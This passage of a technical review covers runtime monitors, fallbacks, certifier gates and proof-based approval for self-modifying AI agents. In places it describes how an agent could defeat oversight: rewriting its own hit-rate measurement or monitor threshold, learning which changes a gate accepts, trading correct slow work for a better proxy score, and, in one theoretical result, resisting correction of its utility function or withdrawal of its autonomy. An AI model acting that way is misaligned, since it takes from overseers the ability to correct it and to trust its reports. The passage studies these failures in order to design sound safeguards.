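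Excluding valid conditions makes the agent less useful. Including unsafe conditions is the more serious error for safety, and it can happen because the method measures where records are dense, not whether the recorded conditions were safe. If the web service showed outdated prices every Friday for a year, a domain built from that year's traffic would include Fridays unless someone labelled them as failures. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they have not tested mislabelled records or operating conditions that drift away from the data.

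The method also needs continuous variables, such as requests per second. There is no obvious distance between permission to read a file and permission to delete it. For a software agent, data could help to set limits on load or timing, but people would still have to write the limits on tools and permissions. They would also have to decide which records to use in defining the domain. If the company rebuilt the domain each month from the agent's own activity, any new behaviour that went unnoticed for long enough would become part of the approved conditions.

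### Three layers of assumptions and guarantees

A written domain is useful only if something checks the agent against it at the right moment. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks, each with a contract made up of an assumption and a guarantee. Its example is a care-home robot directed by a language model. A caregiver asks the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if a resident needs it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

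| Layer | When it checks | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | An authorised person made the request | The plan covers only authorised rooms, handles the water correctly and breaks no policy |
| Operational | After the sensors report, before the robot acts | The user layer's guarantee holds | The robot acts only inside its domain, and the layer blocks any part of the plan that falls outside |
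| Functional | Continuously while the robot moves | The operational layer's guarantee holds, including any speed limit | No collision and no excessive force, with a correction or safe stop after any violation |

Suppose the plan passes the first check. Room 15 turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure, so the operational layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but within the domain if the robot drives slowly, so the same layer sets a speed limit. When a resident steps into the corridor, the functional layer makes the robot wait.

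The operational layer also sets the autonomy level, the permitted tools and the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint, which Bensalem and colleagues together call the autonomy envelope. The autonomy level can therefore drop as conditions worsen while the agent remains approved.

The layers' reliabilities combine by simple arithmetic. Suppose the user layer's guarantee fails on 1% of tasks, the operational layer's on 2% and the functional layer's on 3%. Even if the failures never overlap, they affect at most 6% of tasks, so all three guarantees hold on at least 94%. In symbols, with p for the probability that each guarantee holds:

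P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

Engineers can get an exact figure if they measure each layer only on tasks where the earlier guarantees held. They then multiply the results:

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

If those conditional figures were 99%, 98% and 97%, the product would be about 94.1%. Neither formula requires the failures to be independent.

The second formula also shows that every later guarantee assumes the robot is inside its domain, so none of them applies once it leaves. The 97% for the functional layer comes from runs in which the robot was inside its domain and under its speed limit. If the corridor goes completely dark, the robot may need more distance to stop than its sensors cover. It might still avoid everyone, but the 97% no longer applies.

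Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees to weaken gradually, so that a small breach of an assumption causes only a proportionate loss. That requires a way to measure the size of a breach. Such measures exist for time and speed, but nobody has a suitable one for the meaning of a plan that a language model wrote.

Each set of probabilities applies only to the model it was estimated for, which is a more immediate problem for self-modifying systems. If the operator updates or replaces that model, the contracts stay the same, but someone has to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. Even for a fixed model, Bensalem and colleagues have no complete method for estimating them, because standard statistical bounds assume independent samples and each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps. They regard the formulas as a target for certification that nobody can yet meet.

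Bensalem and colleagues claim that three layers are structurally required because some information becomes available later than other information. Nobody can check a plan against the state of a corridor before observing the corridor. This is a good argument for checking at several stages, but it doesn't establish that three are enough, and they say that groups of agents would need a further layer to check the messages between them.

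### A guarantee that ignores the untrusted part

The Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, aims to provide a guarantee that does not depend on how the agent behaves, and so needs no new estimate each time the agent rewrites itself. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s, partly to let operators upgrade control software while the machine it controls keeps running.

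The Simplex design has an untrusted component that does the work, a runtime monitor, a verified fallback and a switching rule. Bensalem and colleagues give each of their layers similar parts: a monitor, a guardrail that enforces limits, and a fallback policy. In Simplex, engineers define a set S of safe states, then find a smaller set R of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system inside S indefinitely. The untrusted component may stay in control only as long as every state it could reach before the fallback takes over lies in R.

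The proof goes one interval at a time. The system starts in R. If the monitor finds that every state reachable in the next interval is in R, the system will still be in R at the end of that interval, whatever the untrusted component does. Otherwise, the fallback takes over while the system is still recoverable and keeps it in S. The same reasoning applies to every later interval.

This proof relies on facts about the monitor, the fallback and the surrounding system. Its only assumption about the untrusted component is that something outside the component limits how much it can do in one interval. The proof does not depend on the component's code, so an agent could rewrite that code repeatedly without affecting the guarantee. The proof does not require a gate on proposed changes, though one might still be worthwhile.

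The guarantee covers only what S includes. It also allows useless rewrites, because a service that always runs in the fallback is still safe.

### Testing the conditions on the cache

Suppose the company's database can handle 1,500 requests a second. At the maximum load of 5,000, the cache must answer at least 70% of requests to keep the database from overloading. A small fixed program measures the hit rate every ten seconds, and switching to the old eviction routine takes another two seconds.

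The monitor has to switch early enough that the old routine takes over before the hit rate falls below the 70% limit. Suppose other fixed code limits how fast the new routine may discard pages, so that the hit rate can fall by at most one percentage point a second. It could then fall 12 points before the old routine takes over, so the monitor has to switch at 82%. Without the limit on discarding, a faulty routine could empty the cache between two measurements, and no threshold would be safe. Tan notes that a cache makes each replacement decision in nanoseconds, so running a slow check on every eviction isn't practical either.

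If the fallback is a person, the operator has to measure whether that person responds in time. Kang and colleagues define an intervention probability, the chance that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set limit, and propose estimating it from records such as acknowledgement logs. Someone who approves everything within a second responds quickly enough but provides little protection. Hsu and colleagues would also test the quality of approvals by occasionally inserting harmless but incorrect proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

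The monitor, the fallback, and everything they depend on also have to lie outside the agent's change scope. If the eviction routine reports its own hit rate, the agent can alter the measurement without touching the monitor. The same problem arises if the agent can edit the file with the 82% threshold or a library that the old routine uses. For similar reasons, Kang and colleagues want an agent's records kept where it cannot rewrite them, and want operators to have at least two independent ways of halting it.

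A monitor that runs on the same language model as the agent may share its weaknesses. Suppose the agent makes a harmful change 1% of the time and the monitor misses 1% of harmful changes. If these errors are independent, harm gets through once in 10,000 attempts. But if the same weakness in the model causes both, the monitor could miss every harmful change, and harm would get through once in 100. When failures are shared, assuming independence makes the estimate too optimistic for a component and the monitor meant to catch its mistakes. Bensalem and colleagues observe the opposite effect for their three layers, where the estimate is too pessimistic because one bad task accounts for several failures at once.

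Faulty data can also outlast the code that created it. Suppose a new routine marks old pages as valid for another year. The monitor detects slow responses and restores the old routine, which serves the outdated pages as its specification requires. Emptying the cache would remove them, but it would also send all 5,000 requests a second to a database built for 1,500. The service was therefore outside the recoverable set even while its hit rate looked normal. The company could avoid this by having fixed code set the expiry times, so that the agent's routine only chooses which pages to discard. Agents that keep notes have the same problem. If version 12 writes a bad instruction into memory and the operator restores version 1 of the code, version 1 will read that instruction.

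The last condition is that the harm can be undone, and the cache meets it only partly. A visitor who waited for a slow page can continue once the old routine is back, but if a customer bought something at an outdated price, the order remains after the switch and the company has to honour or cancel it. Kang and colleagues' migration case has the same limitation, since a successful rollback reconnects the server but doesn't undo the hours customers spent without service.

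### Emails and payments

Hsu and colleagues rate twelve classes of action largely by how easily someone can undo them. Drafts are fully reversible, messages to people outside the organisation are hard to reverse, and moving funds is irreversible. Changes to permissions or infrastructure are irreversible and also "risk-amplifying", because they can enable further actions.

For an agent that sends emails, the obvious fallback is to stop sending, which is easy to verify but does nothing about a message that has already reached the wrong customer. The Simplex proof could still apply if the monitor detected every harmful email before it left. The cache monitor only has to compare a hit rate with 82%, but the email monitor would have to determine whether the attachment belongs to the recipient and whether the refund in the message is real.

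That judgement depends on the kinds of mistake the agent makes. A monitor that catches most of version 1's errors may miss a new kind of error in version 20, so its tested catch rate does not carry over to the rewritten agent. For irreversible actions that need such judgement, Simplex loses the property that made it attractive for self-modifying systems.

An operator can recover some of the protection by changing the action. Holding each email in an outbox for ten minutes makes it reversible during that time, but this helps only if someone or something can find the error before the email is sent. Hsu and colleagues similarly class a trade with a cancellation window as partially reversible. The operator can also let the agent draft the email and have a person send it, so that the agent lacks what Dai and colleagues call "commitment authority". This benefit disappears if the person approves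 without reading. Judging by actions alone, Hsu and colleagues consider a copilot that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval riskier than a fully autonomous agent that can only read.

For payments, a fixed limit can provide a weaker guarantee that still holds after the agent rewrites itself. Suppose a separate payment service refuses any transfer above £50 and any more than 20 transfers a day. The agent can then misdirect at most £1,000 a day, whatever its code does. The service checks only the size and number of transfers, so the limit holds even if the agent makes new kinds of mistake. The company has to decide whether it can accept that loss, because the service would still allow 20 wrong payments a day.

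### Who can update the trusted parts

All of these protections depend on who can change the monitor, the fallback and the limits. An attacker who gains permission to update code can replace the monitor instead of having to defeat it, so that permission is itself a target. Kang and colleagues make a related point about network defence, that attackers can target the logs and guardrails themselves.

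A self-modifying workflow adds to this exposure because its update process runs routinely, and the agent that writes the updates may read material from outsiders, such as web traffic or customer messages. If the agent is allowed to update only the untrusted component, the monitor and the limits still constrain an attacker who influences it. This protection is lost if one credential can update both the eviction routine and the monitor.

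Freezing the trusted parts permanently would leave their faults unfixed, and Kang and colleagues include timely safety updates among the conditions an operator must meet. Someone must therefore have the authority to update the monitor and fallback, with credentials the agent cannot use. Unlike a rewrite of the eviction routine, each of these updates changes a component the Simplex proof describes, so engineers must verify the new version before relying on the proof again.

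## What can be proved about a system that rewrites itself

The Simplex proof remains valid when code changes because it includes no claims about that code. A more ambitious approach lets a system rewrite any part of itself, including its safeguards, if it first proves that the change is beneficial. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known version, a mathematical design for a program that approves or rejects its own changes.

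### Rewriting only after a proof

A Gödel machine has one part that performs its task, such as choosing pages to evict, and another that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms, statements that a proof may assume, which describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function assigns a number to future success and accounts for the resources that computation uses.

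The proof searcher tries out candidate rewrites until it can prove, for one of them, that

utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of continuing with the present code

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber proves that switching at that moment is better than waiting for any rewrite the searcher would have found later. Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of later rewrites.

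This guarantee needs consistent axioms, and it applies only where those axioms are true. To prove that a new eviction routine will help, the cache agent needs axioms about future traffic. If it assumes that each Friday's traffic resembles the previous Friday's, the proof will be of little use on a Friday when a sale changes the traffic.

The machine also ignores every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. But computing time would probably limit the machine long before unprovability did. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries all proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If the program that finds the proof consists of 20 instructions from a set of ten, the search can take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program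 alone. This factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, so the search is optimal if constant factors are ignored. The machine may later speed up its own searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the original one.

Schmidhuber is not worried by these limits because, he argues, people cannot do much without a proof either. But engineers routinely accept unproven changes based on tests and experience. Some changes are easy to prove beneficial, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead. It is much harder to prove that a new eviction routine will handle unpredictable traffic better, so a strict Gödel machine might never replace the old one.

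### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Proofs become harder still when the rewritten program will also approve rewrites. Suppose version 1 of the cache agent takes an action only if a formal system T proves the action safe. Version 2 is faster but follows the same rule, with the same T. Before handing over control, version 1 has to prove in T that everything version 2 does will be safe.

Version 1 cannot check those actions one by one, because it cannot predict which ones version 2 will take. It can establish from the code that version 2 takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. To conclude that version 2's actions are safe, it also needs the premise that any action T proves safe is safe.

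Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules that step out. For any formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P itself. The argument is short:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's method for writing sentences about themselves makes this possible.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and the two together give P. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
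3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P".
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give "if T proves L, then P". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it proves P, by the reasoning in step 2.

If P is "this action is safe" and T could prove the missing step for every action, T would also prove every action safe, including deleting the database. A system T that proves only true statements therefore cannot prove the missing step for every action, so version 1 cannot approve version 2 in this way. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

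One way around this is to have version 1 reason in a stronger system, T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. Version 1 can then approve a successor that uses plain T. But each version has to reason in a weaker system than the one before. To reach version 50, version 1 would need 49 such axioms, each covering the system built so far. Version 50 would be left with plain T and could not approve a successor by this argument.

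An endless descending sequence of systems would not run out, but it would create a different problem. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day. Version 1 proves that version 2 will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to version 2. Version 2 leaves it to version 3 for the same reason, and so on forever. Each version acts on a proof that the button will be pressed, so none ever presses it. Logicians call this the procrastination paradox.

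Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study "tiling" agents, which approve building agents much like themselves, with similar goals. The researchers found technical ways around the obstacle for some agents that reason by proof, but no satisfactory rule for agents that have to act on probabilities. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, addresses the wider problem of reasoning reliably about future versions far more intelligent than the current one. Predicting such a successor's decisions in detail would require being as capable as the successor, so the current version has to rely on the successor's general properties.

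Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this to sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self. One kind of agent chooses its whole policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. They show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided the environment rewards only its behaviour and not how it reasons.

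Demski and colleagues also treat an agent that makes one decision at a time, but only by assuming that its decisions never work against each other. This assumption can fail. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to choose red or green and erases its memory in between. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. An agent that expects to choose red the other time will choose red this time as well, although choosing green both times would pay more. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", present their proofs as sketches, and say that such theorems are far from practical advice.

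The Löbian obstacle affects a system that must use its own logic to justify trusting its successors. It matters less to a company that keeps a fixed proof checker outside the agent's change scope, because each action of version 50 would still need a proof that the same checker accepts. The company's engineers have their own reasons to believe that T proves only true statements, but T cannot prove this about itself, so the approach depends on the engineers being right.

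### No perfect automatic gate

Löb's theorem leaves open how well a separate program could judge proposed changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simple model. The current agent is a program p, and a proposed replacement is q. A true score J measures what people actually want from a program and may be impossible to compute. The gate, which the paper calls a certifier, is a procedure V that examines both programs and always returns either 1 to accept the replacement or 0 to reject it.

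- V is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p).
- V is complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

A certifier is sound if it never accepts a change that fails to improve the system, even a harmless one, and complete if it never blocks a real improvement. Moser and colleagues prove that no certifier can be both if it has to work for all programs.

Their proof uses a very simple score. J(p) is 1 if program p stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise J(p) is 0. Let the current program p output 0, so that its score is 0. Now write q to run the gate on the pair (p, q) and do the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

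- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. Its score is 0, so V has accepted a change that improves nothing.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. Its score is 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

The program q is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. To run the gate on its own code, q needs access to that code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and rates some programs better than others. One example is a score of 1 for never serving an expired page and 0 otherwise.

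Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result for certifiers is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. Their proof also gives, for any given gate, a concrete program that defeats it, and it extends to tasks that look easier.

One such task is search. A company might be content with a procedure that finds one improvement whenever the agent has proposed any, rather than a verdict on every possible rewrite. The procedure may even read the code that generates the proposals. Moser and colleagues construct a list on which any such procedure fails. The first proposal is a program q, and all the others are copies of p. They write q to output 0 if the search selects q, and 1 if it doesn't. If the search selects q, it has chosen a program that is no better than p. If it doesn't, q is an improvement, and the search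 has missed it by either reporting that none exists or returning a copy of p.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every pair of programs. If it flips ten coins, an ordinary program could run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences and adopt the more common verdict, which would always be right. That program would be a sound and complete certifier, which cannot exist. The same argument applies to any gate that finishes on every sequence of flips.

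Hiding the gate's code stops a particular agent from constructing q, but q still exists, so the gate still cannot be right about all programs. An agent can also learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts and comments, without seeing its code. Giving the gate a memory does not help, because in each state it is an ordinary certifier that some program defeats.

The theorem covers only computable procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that uses a person's judgment. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the automated loop, but it doesn't show that the person's judgment is sound.

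### What bounded tests can guarantee

Real gates run a program for a limited time and look at the result. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score J_T, which is 1 if the program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. J_T is a proxy score because a program that gives the right answer after more than T steps still scores 0.

This score, J_T, makes a sound and complete search possible. Their Theorem 3 requires limits on the time to run each program (T), the number of proposals (B) and the time to generate each proposal (T_E). The search runs the current program, then generates and runs the proposals one at a time, and returns the first that scores higher. If T is 1,000 steps, B is 20 and T_E is 500 steps, the simulated programs take at most 1,000 + 20 × (500 + 1,000) = 31,000 steps. The search is sound because it only returns a proposal that raises J_T. It is complete because it finds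 one whenever the agent generates all its proposals in time and at least one of them raises J_T.

The self-referring program q is no longer a problem. It would have to run the entire search inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it times out and scores 0. The limits may vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, but only if the environment has finitely many actions and observations and the gate can calculate the exact probability of each outcome. Even then, the number of histories to evaluate grows quickly, reaching up to 10²⁰ with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps. Nobody has exact probabilities for how customers will use a website, so a company would have to estimate the score from a sample of traffic. It would then have statistical evidence about the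 proxy instead of the theorem's guarantee.

### Every change accepted, and the true score falls

A gate that applies the proxy score without error can still make a system worse. Moser and colleagues prove this in Proposition 2 with a chain of updates that a small example can reproduce.

Suppose the agent also maintains six overnight jobs that rebuild old pages. The gate runs each job for at most ten seconds and counts the correct results. In version 0, every job gives a correct result after eleven seconds. That is fast enough for overnight work, so the true score is 6, but the proxy score is 0. Each new version then makes one job fast and breaks another:

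| Version | Correct within ten seconds | Correct but slower | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Jobs 1–6 | None | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | Job 1 | Jobs 2–5 | Job 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | Jobs 1–2 | Jobs 3–4 | Jobs 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Jobs 1–3 | None | Jobs 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and each decision is correct by the score it measures. In general, with 2k tasks, k updates raise the proxy score from 0 to k and lower the true score from 2k to k. The agent can cause this just by replacing slow, correct work with fast work on fewer tasks, without deceiving anyone or referring to the gate.

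An engineer would probably notice a starting proxy score of zero, but the example doesn't depend on it. If we add ten quick jobs that every version gets right, the proxy score rises from 10 to 13 out of 16 while the true score falls from 16 to 13. Regression tests don't catch the problem because each job that breaks had already timed out in the earlier tests, so no test that used to pass fails.

A longer test does catch it. With a limit of fifteen seconds, the score would drop from 6 to 5 at the first update, and the gate would reject that update. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend quick tests for each update and occasional tests with a larger budget. If the company ran the longer test only after every third update, it could lose three jobs before it noticed. How fast the loss can grow when an agent adapts to the testing schedule is an open problem. A longer time limit reveals only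 the losses that the short limit hid. If the score doesn't account for expired prices, even a week-long test would not reveal them.

Proposition 2 shows that such chains exist, but it does not show that they are common. It also assumes that the gate uses the same score throughout, so it does not cover an agent that may revise its own tests.

### Agents that choose their own changes

Other theoretical work removes the gate and examines which changes an agent would choose for itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that, at every step, chooses an action in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. The agent tries to maximise expected utility, and its designers decide how it calculates that.

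An agent that earns utility by winning at chess might be able to use a bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. Everitt and colleagues' "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it makes the replacement and stops caring about chess. Their "ignorant" agent assumes its current policy will keep choosing its moves whatever changes it makes, so it is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. Their "realistic" agent predicts how its modified self would play and judges the result by its current utility function. It leaves the function alone because the modified agent would win fewer games.

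Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless for a realistic agent that always chooses optimally. In the situations it reaches, each later policy does exactly as well as the first policy would have, as measured by the original utility function. The agent may still change its code, for instance to run faster, but never in a way that lowers its expected utility.

This result also means that if the operators specified the utility function badly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it, since a corrected agent would score worse on the old function. It might also stop itself from learning new goals or from exploring. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering outside the agent, such as altering the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Staged autonomy relies on the operator being able to withdraw a level, and such an agent could have a reason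 to prevent that.

The theorem also requires perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this requirement and find that small errors can have large effects. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so that a unit earned one step later counts only γ as much. The most it can earn from any point on is 1/(1 − γ). At the start, its choices may cost it at most ε compared with the best possible ones. By step t, the expected loss from then on, compared with keeping the original policy, can be as large as

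min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The reason is that a loss of size δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The agent's initial choice can therefore allow a very large loss if it comes late enough.

With γ = 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10 units. If ε is 0.01, a thousandth of that maximum, the worst-case loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.13 at step 25 and about 1.75 at step 50. By step 67 it reaches 10, the most the agent can earn. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, deteriorates more slowly. If its initial error is also a thousandth of its maximum, the worst-case loss takes 689 steps to become total.

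Other kinds of imperfection don't grow in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, the worst-case loss with γ = 0.9 is 0.2 units at any time. If its predictions are off by 0.01, the bound is about 1.65 units. Such an agent never adopts a policy that looks worse by its own slightly mistaken standards, so the mistake stays the same size. Even so, the bound for wrong predictions is larger than the bound for imperfect choices until about step 50.

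Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case, assuming that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct it. They do not claim that real agents will deteriorate this fast. They also assume near-perfect choices at the start but not afterwards. If someone could show at each later step that the agent was still within ε of the best possible choice, the loss from then on could not exceed ε, by definition. This would mean renewing the evidence after every change, but nobody knows how to measure the best possible choice for a real agent.

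*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes an architecture that rewrites much of itself but must never rewrite the part that manages its motivations, since that could let it break its designers' constraints. Protecting that part would prevent the hedonistic agent's mistake, but would not by itself prevent the decline that Tětek and colleagues describe. In their model, people judge every version of the agent by the same utility function, and the loss comes from the agent pursuing it in worse and worse ways.

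### Sound gates and limited change scopes

Moser and colleagues rule out only a gate that is both sound and complete. Either property alone is easy to get, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful sound gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a fixed, reliable checker can verify. The Gödel machine works this way. Every gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could list every change such a gate would accept by working through all possible proofs, but no program can list all the real improvements. This is because some of them replace a program that runs forever without producing an answer, and no general method can confirm that a program will never produce one.

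For safety, rejecting a good change is often the right error to make. A company that rejects a better eviction routine loses some speed, while one that accepts a faulty routine may charge customers the wrong price. The agent-harness gate that turned down a useful change also erred on the side of caution, although it relied on statistics and could still accept a faulty one.

The program that defeats a gate is also a worst case, and most rewrites of a cache are nothing like it. Moser and colleagues note that their construction fails if the agent generates its proposals without any information about the gate. They consider that a strong restriction, because the agent can learn even from a record of acceptances and rejections, and they describe the gaming of evaluators as already routine. A gate's error rate may therefore be higher on proposals from an agent that has had months to learn what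 passes than on ordinary proposals.

A narrow change scope makes the gate's task easier. If the cache agent may set its threshold only to a whole number of minutes from one to sixty, a correct gate exists for any fixed program, because the gate can be a list of 60 verdicts. Engineers still have to find the right verdicts, but they can replay recorded traffic against every setting. At Tan's next grade, self-rewriting, the number of possible programs is unlimited, and no automatic gate can judge all of them correctly. The same is true at the lower grade if the settings amount to an interpreted program that can run without limit.

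The impossibility theorems apply to judging a program before it runs. An operator who grants the higher autonomy level can therefore still rely on a runtime monitor and a fallback where the harm is reversible.

Where harm is irreversible, more depends on the gate rejecting bad changes. If the gate is sound for the true score J, each of the 49 accepted changes from version 1 to version 50 raises J, so version 50 scores higher than version 1 however much the code has changed. A gate that is sound only for a proxy guarantees improvement only on that proxy. If the gate is only likely to be right about each change, the chance of at least one false acceptance can grow with every change it accepts.

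## How risk accumulates over a series of self-made changes

Suppose a gate accepts 0.1% of the unsafe changes it examines. If its errors are independent, the probability that it stops 1,000 unsafe changes in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

The figure of 1,000 includes only unsafe proposals. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, the same risk accumulates over 10,000 proposals. Operators seldom know what share of proposals are unsafe, and an agent that rewrites itself can change that share, so the risk figures below assume the worst case, that every proposal is unsafe.

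The chance of at least one false acceptance is never more than the sum of the chances for each change, whether or not the false acceptances are independent. To keep that sum small over an unlimited series, the operator has to make the gate stricter over time. If the false-acceptance rate is 1% for the first change, a quarter of the first rate for the second, a ninth of the first rate for the third and so on, the sum never exceeds about 1.6%, however many changes follow. But a stricter gate tends to reject more good changes.

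### Limited risk and unlimited change

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint from March, examines whether a gate can keep the total risk limited without eventually blocking all useful change. For the nth proposal, δ_n is the probability that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe. TPR_n, the true positive rate, is the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

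- δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 + … is finite.
- TPR_1 + TPR_2 + TPR_3 + … is infinite.

A finite total risk can still be large. If the false acceptance rates add up to 0.1, the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change is at most 10%, but if they add up to 5, accepting one can be almost certain. The condition on TPR means that the gate never permanently stops accepting safe changes, provided the agent keeps proposing them. This condition counts every safe change, including those that improve nothing.

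Scrivens then considers a classifier, a gate that calculates some features of a proposed change and decides from those. The main assumption is overlap: wherever safe changes can fall among the possible feature values, unsafe changes can fall too. Under this assumption,

TPR_n ≤ C × δ_n^β

where C and β are constants that depend on the overlap, and β lies between 0 and 1. The proof applies Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on integrals, to the feature values that the gate accepts. If unsafe changes almost never fall among these values, and safe changes are not vastly more common there, then safe changes can't fall there often either.

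Suppose, for example, that the operator sets δ_n to 0.1/n², so that the rates add up to about 0.16. If the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, we can take β = 2/3 and C = 2.72. TPR_n is then at most 0.59/n^(4/3), and these limits add up to about 2.1. Even if the agent proposed only safe changes forever, the gate would accept at most about two of them on average.

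Scrivens proves that the same thing happens whenever the error rates fall at least as fast as a power law c/n^p, for some constant c and some p above 1, given a technical condition on the overlap. Scrivens concedes that the best possible classifier might meet both conditions if the rates fall more slowly but still have a finite total, as with 1/(n ln² n) from the second change onwards. The impossibility result therefore does not cover every way of limiting risk.

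### The ceiling for a finite number of changes

No real agent makes infinitely many changes. For a finite number, Scrivens derives a ceiling that also covers the slower schedules:

U = N × TPR(B/N), where TPR(δ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

- N is the number of proposed changes.
- B is the total risk budget, the sum of the false-acceptance rates over all N changes. The best classifier spends an equal share, B/N, on each.
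- Δ is the separation, the distance between the average safe change and the average unsafe one on the gate's score, in standard deviations.
- Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
- TPR(δ) is the share of safe changes that the best classifier accepts if it also accepts a share δ of unsafe ones.
- U is the largest number of safe changes that any classifier can accept on average, if all N proposals are safe.

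With a separation of 1 and a total risk budget of 0.1, the gate may accept unsafe changes at a rate of only 0.01% over 1,000 changes. Φ⁻¹(0.0001) is −3.72, adding the separation gives −2.72, and Φ(−2.72) is about 0.3%, so the gate accepts about three safe changes in 1,000. Over a stage of 10 changes, the permitted rate rises to 1%, and the gate accepts about 9% of safe changes. These figures and the ones below are calculated from Scrivens's formula, not measured.

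| Separation | Safe changes accepted, budget spread over 1,000 changes | Safe changes accepted, budget spread over 10 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 24% | 75% |

The top row is close to the largest separation in a companion preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), which reports values from 0.059 to 0.091 for three simulated robots. Scrivens also tried eighteen classifiers on a small neural network that steers a simulated vehicle around obstacles. One classifier accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42.

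Scrivens reports that all eighteen classifiers failed the two conditions, but this adds little to the theorem, because any gate with a constant error rate above zero breaks the risk condition as its total risk grows without limit. The experiments do show how poorly a classifier can perform when its features carry almost no information about safety. But the proposed changes were random changes to a network's weights, so the measured separations need not resemble those for an agent that deliberately rewrites an eviction routine.

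### How long a stage should be

Giving each short stage a new budget of 0.1 raises the share of safe changes the gate accepts from 0.3% to 9%, but the risk still accumulates across stages. A hundred stages of 10 changes have a total budget of 10. If every proposal were unsafe, about ten would get through on average, and the chance of at least one getting through would exceed 99.99%. If the operator instead divided a single budget of 0.1 among the hundred stages, each change would again get 0.01%, and the gate would again accept 0.3% of safe changes.

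Short stages help only if a review between them finds and removes the bad changes. Suppose each review catches 90% of the unsafe changes that the gate let through. Over 100 stages, an average of one would still survive, giving the same 63% chance of at least one unsafe change as in the opening example. To reduce that average to 0.1, the reviews would have to catch 99%.

A review of that quality needs information that the gate didn't have. Scrivens points out that several classifiers that must all agree form a single classifier. If the review looks at the same features as the gate, the ceiling therefore applies to the two combined. A review that uses a week of production data or a longer test can exceed that ceiling because the added evidence in effect increases the separation.

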